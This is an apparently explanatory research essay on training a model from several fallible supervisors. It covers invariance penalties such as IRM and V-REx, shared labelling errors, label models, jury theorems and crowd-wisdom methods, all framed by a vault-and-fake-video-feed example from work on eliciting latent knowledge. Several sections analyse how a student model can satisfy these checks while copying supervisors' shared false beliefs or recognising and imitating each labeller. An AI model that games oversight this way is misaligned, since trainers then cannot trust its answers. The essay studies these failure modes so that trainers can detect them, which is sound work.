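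Even without quirks, the smallest invariant set describes how the video looks and leaves out the diamond's position. The label is a guard's answer, and its direct causes are things the guard can see. The diamond affects the answer only through the picture, so adding its position keeps the set invariant but doesn't improve the prediction. The position on its own is also invariant if all the guards label the same videos, which is why the truthful student could pass in the worked example.

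From here on, a varying feature represents a cue, such as flicker, that supervisors follow to different degrees. A stable feature represents anything that has the same relationship to the labels whichever supervisor gives them.

### Two bits and two supervisors

Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to a label and two bits, all coded as +1 or −1. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The bit $X_2$ stands for its colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments, so each environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$.

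In the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), colour predicts the label better than shape does. A predictor trained on the pooled data outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1 and −0.31 when the shape is +1 and the colour is −1, so its output has the same sign as the colour whenever the two conflict. IRM outputs half the shape bit and ignores the colour, so its loss is 0.375 however often the colour is wrong. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time, the pooled predictor's loss rises to 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always answering zero. IRMv1 approaches the same predictor as IRM when its penalty weight is large.

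Supervisor 1's answers match a cue 90% of the time, and supervisor 2's match it 80% of the time. IRM drops the cue, as a trainer with several supervisors would hope, even though the cue predicts both supervisors' answers better than the stable bit does.

The stable bit that IRM keeps could be either a fact or a shared belief, as in the worked example. It differs from the label in a quarter of cases, and the data don't show which of the two is wrong. Kamath and colleagues define the model by drawing a label and flipping it at random to get the bit. In their experiments they instead start from the image and flip the label, and they note that the two procedures are equivalent.

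The case described earlier, in which IRMv1 did worse than pooled training once the colour reversed, has the environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). A little algebra shows why IRMv1 fails there. Let the student output $a$ when both bits are +1 and $b$ when the shape is +1 and the colour −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. IRMv1 requires outputs multiplied by errors to average zero in each environment, which here means

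$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta_e)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta_e)=a(0.9-\beta_e)+b(\beta_e-0.1)$$

Both sides are straight lines in $\beta_e$, so if they are equal at two values of $\beta_e$, they are equal at all values, and environments beyond the first two add no constraint. Comparing the slopes leaves two possibilities, $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The first gives IRM's answer of 0.8, along with the useless answer of zero. The second gives $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$ (or the same numbers swapped), which depends on the colour more than the pooled solution of 0.938 and 0.446 does. When the average $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29, this second solution also fits the training data better than IRM's answer, so IRMv1 selects it.

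The same algebra for other values of $\alpha$ shows that these extra solutions exist only if the stable bit differs from the label in fewer than about 15% of cases. The flaw therefore appears when supervisors' answers are fairly consistent, which a trainer would normally welcome. However, two supervisors could produce exactly these numbers only by labelling slightly different mixes of inputs, because the bits agree on 74% of the inputs in one environment and 70% in the other.

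Exact invariance is also fragile when labels are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM and its scalar version both work, and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The scalar version, which IRMv1 approaches at a large weight, then returned the predictor that always outputs zero. Statistical tests for invariance can also be unreliable. Patel found that two natural tests, intended to reject truly invariant sets 5% of the time, rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

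### How many supervisors it takes

Two environments were enough for exact IRM because only one feature varied. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied what happens when many do. In their model the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the features follow normal distributions centred on a multiple of the label:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2 I)$$

Here $z_c$ contains the stable features and $z_e$ contains the $d_e$ varying features. The vector $\mu_e$ gives how strongly each varying feature is associated with the label in environment $e$. The student sees a mixture of all the features. If the mixing is linear, then, barring numerical coincidences, the best solution to IRM uses only the stable features if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$.

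An example with two supervisors and two cues shows the idea of the proof. Suppose flicker has a strength of 2 for supervisor 1 and 1 for supervisor 2, while darkness has strengths of 1 and 2. Neither cue is invariant, but their sum has a strength of 3 and the same amount of noise for both supervisors, so the same classifier on the sum is best for both. The sum therefore meets IRM's invariance requirement, and IRM keeps it as a feature because it improves the fit.

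In general, such a blend needs a vector of weights $p$ that satisfies

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every environment } e$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ throughout. That is one equation for each environment, with $d_e$ weights to choose. While the equations do not outnumber the weights, a blend exists. A third supervisor for whom both cues have a strength of 2 would rule out the sum, which then has a strength of 4 for her, and no other blend of the two cues would suit all three supervisors.

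With 100 independent cues, three supervisors are far below the threshold. The solution in Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof keeps $d_e+1-E$ dimensions of the varying features, or 98 of the 100 here. They also proved that below the threshold, a predictor can satisfy the IRM condition using only varying features. If those features are informative enough, that predictor makes fewer errors on the training environments than the best stable predictor.

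People have many more habits than a project has supervisors, so this seems to be a problem for invariance. How serious it is depends on how the surviving blend affects the student's answers. The flag for disputed inputs in the worked example was such a blend. It combined three private quirks into one feature that meant the same for everyone, and it lowered the student's confidence without changing its answers.

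The answers change when quirks overlap. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of picture fault. Guard A mistakes the first two for theft, guard B the last two, and guard C the first and third, so each fault fools two of the three guards, never all three. A student that notices only whether there is a fault finds that each guard answers "gone" on two thirds of the faulty videos. That feature is therefore invariant across guards, but it leads the student to the wrong answer. A majority vote is also wrong on these videos.

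#### Neural networks are not linear

The linear theorem is encouraging when there are enough supervisors, but Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this reassurance does not extend to non-linear models. They placed a ball around the centre of each training environment's varying features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. They then constructed a predictor that uses only stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, as pooled training would.

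The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of varying features. With 100 such features it can be as small as 4 examples in a million, so the penalty has almost no data to act on. In a new environment whose centre is far from every training centre, nearly every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves as if it had been trained without the penalty. If the varying features also reverse their relation to the label there, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. The same argument applies to the risk variance penalty.

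The construction proves that the penalty tolerates such a predictor, not that training would find one. Applied to supervisors, it suggests that a student could ignore their quirks on inputs like those they labelled but rely on those quirks for unfamiliar questions, which are the ones people want the student to answer. Adding supervisors does not necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues give a continuous family of environments in which training on infinitely many environments from one quarter of the range fails to identify what is invariant over the rest.

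### Supervisors who resemble each other

The number of supervisors is also a poor measure of how much they reveal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, used a linear model with normally distributed data and arrived at a similar count: their general condition for identifying the stable features needs at least one more environment than there are varying dimensions. They then asked how much data the task takes. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

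$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number of stable ones, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the varying features differ between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement. Halving the difference between them quadruples it. In one of their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 took the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. A trainer with a limited budget should therefore prefer a few supervisors with different habits to many with similar ones.

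Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data can identify the stable features if the misleading ones relate to the label the same way in every environment. Errors that all supervisors share are the limiting case of similarity between supervisors.

IRMv1 has an additional weakness here. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that a low training loss forces its penalty to be low. If the risks over all environments add up to at most $\delta$, then in every environment

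$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The reason is that a steep gradient would mean that the loss could fall a long way, and a loss that is already close to zero cannot. Nothing in the bound depends on which features the student uses. When supervisors rarely disagree, a student can fit all of them well by using their quirks, and IRMv1 then has little to penalise. This agrees with the worked example, in which rarer quirks needed larger weights.

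They tested the effect on a regression in which five inputs determine the target and five others are noisy copies of it. The noise differs between the two training environments, and a good student should put no weight on the copies. The modified penalty in the table, which they devised, puts extra weight on the environment with the larger penalty.

| Noise levels in the two environments | Average squared weight on the copies, IRMv1 | With the modified penalty |
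|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.464 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.686 | 0.564 |

As the environments become more alike, IRMv1 relies more on the copies. The modification helps most at the middle setting. At the last setting, where the environments differ little, it removes less than a fifth of the error.

### A student that recognises its supervisors

The bound has an extreme case, since a student with no loss at all has no penalty. With supervisors who contradict each other, this is possible only if the input gives away who is labelling. Let $g(x)$ be the supervisor that input $x$ points to, and $s_e(x)$ the answer that supervisor $e$ gives. The supervisor-conditioned simulator is

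$$f(x)=s_{g(x)}(x)$$

If $g$ is always right, then $R^e(f)=0$ for every supervisor. The risk variance penalty is zero because the risks are equal, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero because the student makes no errors. The exact IRM condition also holds, because whenever this student answers yes, the label is yes, whichever supervisor gave it.

In the worked example this beats even the shared-belief student's 10%, so both penalties select the simulator at every weight, even though it reproduces all the quirks they were supposed to remove. They penalize a student for copying one supervisor everywhere, but not for copying each supervisor in turn.

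This changes only slightly if the supervisors' answers are partly random. The simulator then does best by outputting each supervisor's average answer to the input, which still satisfies the IRM condition. Its risk on each supervisor equals the randomness in that supervisor's answers, so the variance penalty is positive if some supervisors are more random than others.

The IRM condition has a second gap, which concerns features rather than answers. It requires expected labels to match only at feature values that occur in both environments. If one feature identifies the supervisor, such as a name or a revealing timestamp, no value occurs in both environments, so there is nothing to compare. Patel makes the same point about inputs, noting that invariance doesn't constrain a predictor on inputs that one environment lacks. If guard A works nights and guard B works days, a student can learn one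 rule for dark videos and another for bright ones, and comparing the guards won't rule this out.

Even imperfect recognition of the labeller can lower a student's risk. Suppose that, in the worked example, a clue reveals the labeller on 30% of each supervisor's inputs. A student that imitates the labeller on those inputs and gives the shared belief on the rest has a risk of 7% against every supervisor. This is lower than the shared-belief student's risk, and again there is no variance across supervisors.

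If only supervisor 1 is recognisable, the student's risks are 0, 10 and 10%, and the two penalties have different effects. With equal amounts of data and the risks averaged, V-REx gives the shared-belief student a better objective than this one once the penalty weight exceeds 15, although copying some of supervisor 1's quirks still improves the objective. IRM does not penalise this student at any weight, because the student can answer with full confidence on supervisor 1's inputs and with a confidence of 0.8 on the others, and both levels are correct for the supervisors to whom they apply.

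### Whether models can learn individual labellers

These results matter in practice because models can recognise labellers and learn their habits. Geva and colleagues trained a language model to identify which of a dataset's most productive writers had written a given question. Its F1 scores for the top five writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI, a much larger dataset with hundreds of writers.

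The same experiments show why a model would benefit from learning this. Adding the writer's identity to the input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. These people wrote all or part of the inputs, so a model could recognise their style. If a supervisor only answers other people's questions, her style isn't in the input, but the topic, the time or the labelling software could still identify her.

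A model given the labeller's identity can predict that person's answers rather than an average. In one example from *You Are What You Annotate*, four people rated the sentiment of the same sentence at −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for each of them. With a learned vector for each person and another summarising that person's past labels, it predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2. Over the whole sentiment dataset, the vectors raised a small model's accuracy on individual labels from 47% to 65%. For people absent from the training data, they lowered accuracy from 44% to 38%, so the model had learned patterns largely specific to particular people.

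A model can learn an individual's habits from little data. Zhang and colleagues held back 15% of their crowd workers' labels and tried to predict them. Their model reached an F1 of 77.1, against 68.2 for a model trained on the pooled labels, although the average worker had labelled only 6% of the sentences. However, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trained a separate model for each annotator and found that the models were weaker for annotators with few labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), though, cites earlier work in which even a few labels per person gave much better results than a general model if they were on highly controversial items.

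These researchers wanted to predict individuals, and most of them supplied the identities. A trainer who hopes to remove quirks would withhold names, but the student may still be able to infer who gave each label. Having every supervisor label a random sample from the same pool helps prevent this, because a single input then carries no information about its labeller. On a disputed input, the student can then do no better than the average answer.

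*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) found that a set of inputs from the same environment can identify that environment even when environments overlap so much that no single input can. The more similar the environments are, the larger the set has to be. This is a practical concern because language models read long contexts. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) use the effect deliberately. Their model reads unlabelled examples from a new environment as they arrive and adapts its predictions to that environment.

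Assigning inputs at random stops the student from recognising a supervisor by their inputs, because every supervisor's set of inputs then looks alike. But the student can still recognise the supervisor if the context also contains their earlier answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained each choice in writing. A classifier identified the annotator from one label and its explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With groups of 50, it was right 96% of the time. The explanations contributed much of this accuracy, so identifying someone from yes-or-no answers alone would presumably require more answers.

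A trainer can test for the problem without clean labels by training a separate classifier to guess the supervisor from exactly what the student will see, including any earlier examples in the context. If the classifier beats chance, it has found a clue that the student could also use. Failure to beat chance is weaker evidence that there is no such clue, since the student may be a much stronger model than the classifier.

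## Theory of shared error: what disagreement between supervisors cannot reveal, and what can

A trainer who hid the supervisors' identities and removed every quirk would still be left with the errors that all the supervisors make. Li and Cai give a short argument for why comparing supervisors cannot uncover these. As before, each label is the truth plus the supervisor's error, written here as $g_j=f+e_j$ for supervisor $j$. Now take any function $h$ of the input, add it to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

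$$g_j=f+e_j=(f+h)+(e_j-h)$$

Adding $h$ to the truth $f$ and subtracting $h$ from every supervisor's error $e_j$ leaves every label unchanged, so the data fit both cases equally well. The difference between two supervisors' labels is $e_j-e_k$ in either case, because $h$ cancels. Disagreements therefore reveal the supervisors' errors only relative to one another.

In the worked example with 100 inputs, the three supervisors give the same labels whether they share 10 errors or none, so a trainer calculates the same quirk rates from their disagreements. Disagreement sets a lower limit on error but no upper limit. If two supervisors disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%.

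*Integrated Weak Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about classification. A trainer who doesn't know how the supervisors distort the truth can change the assumed truth, adjust the assumed distortion to compensate, and get the same distribution of labels. In the simplest case, the trainer swaps every true yes and no and assumes that the supervisors are usually wrong. Where no correct labels exist, the paper starts from the majority vote, which works well in its experiments but assumes that the majority is usually right.

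A training method that uses only the inputs, the labels and the supervisors' identities, as invariance penalties do, must behave identically in both worlds. Li and Cai's result also covers procedures that use randomness or train any number of trial students, but it assumes the learner is the same in both worlds. That assumption can fail for a pretrained language model. The model may contain information that did not come from its supervisors, and it would have been trained on different text if the world were different. Comparing the supervisors doesn't add to this information where they all make the same mistake.

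### Two worlds with the same labels

The missing information can change what a trainer ought to do. Li and Cai show this with three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1. Two supervisors give the labels

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

The truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ in the plus world and $-(\tfrac12u+v)$ in the minus world. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but has no access to $v$. If the trainer mixes the labels with weight $t$ on supervisor 1 and $1-t$ on supervisor 2, the student learns $(4t-2)u+z$. Its mean squared error in the two worlds is

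$$R_+(t)=2+\big(4t-\tfrac52\big)^2,\qquad R_-(t)=2+\big(4t-\tfrac32\big)^2$$

The constant 2 is one unit for $z$, which the student includes although it is unrelated to the truth, plus one for $v$, which the student cannot see. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in the plus world, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the minus world. Using one world's weights in the other gives an error of 3 instead of 2. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai proved that no method without clean labels can guarantee a lower expected error.

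Whether to train a student at all also depends on the world. In the plus world, a student trained on supervisor 1 alone has an error of 4.25, which is worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the minus world, the same student has an error of 8.25, which is better than the supervisor's 11.25.

Li and Cai's theorems about weights assume squared loss and a single linear learner, such as a linear output layer on fixed features, that the trainer applies to every supervisor's labels. Li and Cai study how to weight supervisors, not invariance penalties, and their experiments use synthetic data. The shift argument needs none of these restrictions because it concerns only the labels.

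Knowing how the supervisors learned narrows the possibilities, but not always enough. In another of their examples, the truth is $u+v+2z$ in one world and $u+v-2z$ in the other. Supervisor 1 is the best predictor that uses only $u$, and supervisor 2 is the best that uses only $v$, so their labels are $u$ and $v$ in both worlds. The trainer knows exactly how each supervisor was made and that each has a mean squared error of 5. The student has one feature, proportional to $u-v+2z$. If the weights on the supervisors cannot be negative, the student should learn only from supervisor 1 in one world and only from supervisor 2 in the other, and the wrong choice raises its error from about 4.8 to 7.5. Neither supervisor observes $z$, just as none of the guards can see whether the feed is genuine.

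### Jurors who see the same evidence

A similar limit appeared earlier in jury theory. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely than not to be right and that jurors err independently. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) objects that real jurors see the same evidence. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The outsider will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's independence assumption, an outsider who already knows the truth should learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

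In their model, jurors are independent given the evidence, and competence means interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the evidence, interpreted ideally, points to the truth, and let $M_n$ be the probability that most of $n$ jurors reach the ideal interpretation. If jurors are equally competent on all evidence and $n$ is odd, then

$$P(\text{majority is right})=\tau M_n+(1-\tau)(1-M_n)$$

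As the jury grows, $M_n$ approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches $\tau$. For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One juror is right 74% of the time, three jurors 82% and eleven jurors 89%, but no jury exceeds 90%.

If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, even a unanimous guilty verdict in this example cannot make guilt more than 90% probable, however large the jury. Dietrich and List note that a court requiring 95% could not convict even if ten million jurors all voted guilty.

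The guards' shared evidence is the video. Adding guards with different habits will settle how to interpret a flickering picture, but not whether the feed is real. Dietrich and List contrast this with jurors who each inspect the crime scene from a different angle and so bring separate evidence. A guard who opened the vault would also bring separate evidence.

The same limit applies to panels of language models. Let $p$ be each model's accuracy and $\rho$ the average correlation between the models' errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ models as

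$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

which approaches $p(1-p)\rho$, not zero, as $N$ grows. In the worked example, two supervisors are both wrong on 10% of inputs, against the 4% expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375. An unlimited number of supervisors this correlated would steady the vote only as much as 2.7 independent ones.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) adds that someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. Three independent supervisors, each 80% accurate, would all agree on 52% of inputs and be right on 98.5% of those. The three in the worked example are equally accurate but agree on 70% of inputs and are right on only 86% of those.

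A trainer can't infer from the excess agreement alone that the supervisors share errors, because easy questions also make supervisors agree. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a shortfall of disagreement that remains after adjusting for such other causes. But to adjust for easy questions, the trainer has to know how often the supervisors are right, which is what the trainer was trying to find out.

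### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Label models are statistical methods that do try to find this out without clean labels. They estimate how accurate each supervisor is from how often the supervisors agree. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) uses a version that works on three supervisors at a time. Code every answer as +1 or −1, and let $a_j$ be the average of supervisor $j$'s answer times the true answer, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Let $m_{jk}$ be the average product of the answers of supervisors $j$ and $k$, which anyone can calculate from the labels. If the errors are independent given the truth, then $m_{jk}=a_ja_k$. Three supervisors give three such equations, and the solution is

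$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

with similar formulas for the other two. (The positive root assumes that supervisors are right more often than wrong.)

In the worked example, any two supervisors disagree on 20% of inputs, so each $m_{jk}$ is 0.6 and each $a_j$ is 0.775. That corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 89%, but the supervisors' real accuracy is 80%. Independent supervisors with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of inputs, and the formula gives a higher accuracy because these supervisors disagree less often. The estimate is close to 90%, the rate at which each supervisor agrees with the shared belief.

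Some label models allow for dependence between supervisors if the user states which ones depend on each other. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) recovered supervisors' accuracies this way where a model that assumed independence failed. However, its equations come from pairs of supervisors with no direct dependence between them, so there are no equations if every supervisor depends directly on every other.

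Li and Cai found that, to choose a student's weights, a trainer needs each supervisor's error to be uncorrelated with what the student learns from each of the other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, their labels then determine everything about the choice except a scale factor, which a few clean labels can supply. The trainer cannot tell from the supervisors' labels whether the condition holds. If it holds for errors measured against the supervisors' shared belief instead of the truth, the method will recover that belief.

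When only some supervisors share errors, estimates of their accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Six were variants of one small model and scored between 43% and 49%, while four variants of a better model scored between 76% and 83%. Standard estimators ranked the six weak agents as the most reliable because they agreed with each other, and the resulting answers were worse than a majority vote.

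Berti-Equille corrected for this by counting each group of related agents as roughly one vote. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000. But across 2,852 smaller panels drawn from the same agents, the correction helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when that group was the strongest. None of the statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these cases without labels.

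### What clean labels cost

On three of Berti-Equille's four benchmarks, using 20 correctly labelled questions to pick the most accurate agent beat every aggregation method tested. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also advise using trusted examples to choose a voting method for AI judges, because the best method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or only by a small group. A clean label helps because it depends on $f$ alone, so the shift $h$ no longer cancels.

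Picking the best supervisor takes fewer clean labels than finding a rare error they all share. If shared errors cover a fraction $c$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random clean labels include at least one of those inputs is $1-(1-c)^n$.

| Share of inputs with a shared error | Clean labels for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A trainer needs somewhat fewer clean labels if they skip disputed inputs, because supervisors who disagree on a yes-or-no question cannot all be wrong. In the worked example, shared errors make up a seventh of the unanimous inputs, so 20 labels are enough instead of 29. The reduction is smaller when supervisors agree on almost everything. If nobody can check the inputs where the shared errors occur, no number of labels is enough, because every available clean label comes from an input where the supervisors' shared belief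 is true.

Li and Cai derived a more general version of this calculation. They divide the inputs into cells, where cell $\ell$ has probability $p_\ell$ and the truth within it can be as large as $B_\ell$ in either direction. With $n$ random clean labels that contain no noise, the best possible method for choosing weights has a worst-case expected excess error of exactly

$$\sum_\ell p_\ell B_\ell^2(1-p_\ell)^n$$

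The factor $(1-p_\ell)^n$ is the chance that no clean label falls in the cell. Suppose there are ten cells and the sum starts at 10. If each cell holds 10% of the inputs, 100 clean labels bring the sum down to 0.0003. If each holds 0.1%, with correspondingly larger values at stake, 100 labels bring it down only to 9.05. Li and Cai proved that the average products among the supervisors' labels, and among the students trained on them, can be identical in the two cases. The trainer therefore can't tell from these average products how many clean labels are needed.

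Their results on choosing weights are more encouraging when the labels cover the inputs well. The expected excess error from choosing weights with $n$ clean labels is at most proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is at most the number of supervisors minus one. This error doesn't grow with the size of the student, and in their simulations it closely followed the exact formula. They also proved that weak supervisors plus a few clean labels can beat every method that uses the clean labels alone, if the target is complex relative to the number of clean labels and some mixture of supervisors captures most of it.

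These labels only help the trainer find the best mixture, though. The weights add up to 1, so an error that all supervisors make enters every mixture in full. The trainer can remove the part of that error the student reproduces only by correcting the student itself with the clean labels. Li and Cai mention this option but do not analyse it.

Adding clean labels to the training data makes the truthful student fit better only if there are a lot of them. Suppose clean labels carry a share $\kappa$ of the total weight in the worked example. The truthful student has an average risk of $0.20(1-\kappa)$, since it never disagrees with a clean label. The shared-belief student has an average risk of 0.10 for any $\kappa$, because it is wrong on 10% of the clean labels and disagrees with 10% of each supervisor's labels. The truthful student therefore fits better only when $\kappa$ exceeds one half.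 Far fewer clean labels are needed if they are kept out of training and used to choose between trained students.

The labels must also really be clean. Li and Cai point out that if the people who supply them have an unknown bias $b$, the data identify only $f+b$, and the shift argument applies again. For example, an expert who is fooled by the same fake feed as the guards will confirm the guards' answers.

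### An informed dissenter

We can add to the worked example a fourth supervisor who is right on the 10 inputs that the other three all get wrong, but has quirks on 10 other inputs. This supervisor is 90% accurate, better than the other three. The shared-belief student still gives the answers that supervisors 1 to 3 have in common.

| Student | Risk against supervisor 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average risk | Variance |
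|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17.5% | 0.001875 |
| Shared-belief student | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 0.001875 |

The variances are equal, so the risk variance penalty makes no difference at any weight, and shared belief still has the lower average risk. Supervisor 4's knowledge affects the penalty just as a quirk would, because the labels would be exactly the same if the other three were right on those 10 inputs and supervisor 4 had 20 quirks instead of 10.

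Adding any number of informed supervisors with the same quirk rate leaves the variances equal. Truth has the lower average risk only once the informed supervisors outnumber the three who are fooled, and by then a majority vote would also get these inputs right.

A label model does worse than the penalty here. Supervisor 4 disagrees with each of the others on 30% of inputs, so the formula for three supervisors gives supervisor 4 an accuracy of 76% and each of the others 89%. In fact, supervisor 4 is 90% accurate and the others are 80% accurate. All six pairwise agreement rates fit the independence assumption perfectly, so a trainer who checked them would not detect the error.

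#### When the dissenter is more or less careful than the others

The tie between the variances depends on the dissenter having as many quirks as everyone else. Let $q_e$ be supervisor $e$'s quirk rate, and let $F_e$ be 1 if that supervisor makes the shared errors and 0 if not. The truthful student's risk is $q_e+cF_e$ and the shared-belief student's is $q_e+c(1-F_e)$. Subtracting one variance from the other gives

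$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{truthful})-\mathrm{Var}(\text{shared belief})=4c\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,F)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance across supervisors. If the fooled supervisors also have more quirks, the covariance is positive and the penalty counts against the truth. A careful dissenter therefore makes matters worse. In the extreme case the dissenter is never wrong, which is what a trainer would create by adding a set of clean labels as a fourth environment. The truthful student's risks are then 20, 20, 20 and 0%, with a variance of 0.0075, and the shared-belief student's are 10% throughout. Raising the penalty's weight pushes the student away from the clean labels.

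A careless dissenter has the opposite effect. If supervisor 4 has quirks on 20% of inputs, the truthful student's risk is 20% under every supervisor, while the shared-belief student's risks are 10, 10, 10 and 30%. Above a weight of about 6.7, the penalty favours the truthful student over the shared-belief one. However, a student that copies 10 of supervisor 4's quirks and keeps the shared errors also has a risk of 20% under every supervisor. The penalty affects how often the student sides with the dissenter, but doesn't make it do so when the dissenter is right.

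#### What the dissent changes

When all the supervisors agreed on the 10 shared errors, the best invariant student predicted the wrong answer with certainty on those inputs. With supervisor 4 back at 10 quirks, the supervisors now disagree on them, and the IRM condition allows a strictly invariant student to output zero, which favors neither answer.

As with supervisors of unequal accuracy, the student has to give equal weight to each supervisor's dissents. Supervisor 4 dissents alone on 20 inputs (10 errors shared by the others and 10 quirks of its own), and each of the others dissents alone on 10. The best strictly invariant student is therefore neutral on 10 of supervisor 4's 20 dissents and follows the majority with confidence 0.5 on the remaining disputed inputs. Any choice of those 10 fits the labels equally well, so the student may be neutral on all the shared errors or still wrong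 about them with confidence 0.5.

Most of this improvement comes from the dissenter, because pooled training with equal amounts of data also lowers the student's confidence in the wrong answer from 1 to 0.5, the average of three labels against one.

The trainer can also use the disagreement to decide which inputs to check. Half of the inputs on which supervisor 4 disagrees with the other three are shared errors of those three, so five clean labels drawn at random from this group have a 97% chance of including at least one shared error. Without supervisor 4, the trainer needed 20 clean labels from the unanimous inputs for a 95% chance. Focusing on the disputed inputs works only if someone can check them.

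Supervisors who are right when most others are wrong may be quite common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. So on about 14% of the questions, the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

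### Asking supervisors about each other

One way to find an informed minority without clean labels is to ask the supervisors an additional question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, and the minority who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because both sides were about equally confident.

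They proved that no method based on votes and confidence alone can always work, even if respondents are ideally rational. In their counterexample, two thirds of people vote yes with a confidence of 2/3 and the rest vote no with a confidence of 5/6 on each of two questions, but the right answer is no to one and yes to the other. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a related result from economics, that without very strong assumptions even the beliefs of infinitely many people do not reveal the truth.

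Prelec and colleagues therefore also asked respondents to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule chooses it. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions, which included diagnoses by dermatologists and prices of artworks. On state capitals it made 48% fewer.

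The experiments tested people, not trained models or invariance penalties, but the extra question, which asks each person to predict the others' answers, can help identify an informed dissenter. A guard who knows about fake feeds will say that the diamond is gone and predict that the others will say it is safe. A guard with a quirk about flicker will probably expect the others to agree. These predictions distinguish the two guards even when their labels are the same. However, a guard who is mistaken and knows that his view is unpopular would still look like an expert.

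The method also works only if somebody has the relevant knowledge. Prelec and colleagues note that it yields the answer best supported by the available evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading. If the fake feed fools every guard, they will all say "safe" and predict that the others will too, so neither answer will be more popular than expected.

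## What work on eliciting latent knowledge says about using many supervisors

When a fake feed fools every supervisor, asking them more questions doesn't help. The student may still have more accurate information than they do, as the predictor does in the diamond example. Several proposals for eliciting that information use more than one supervisor.

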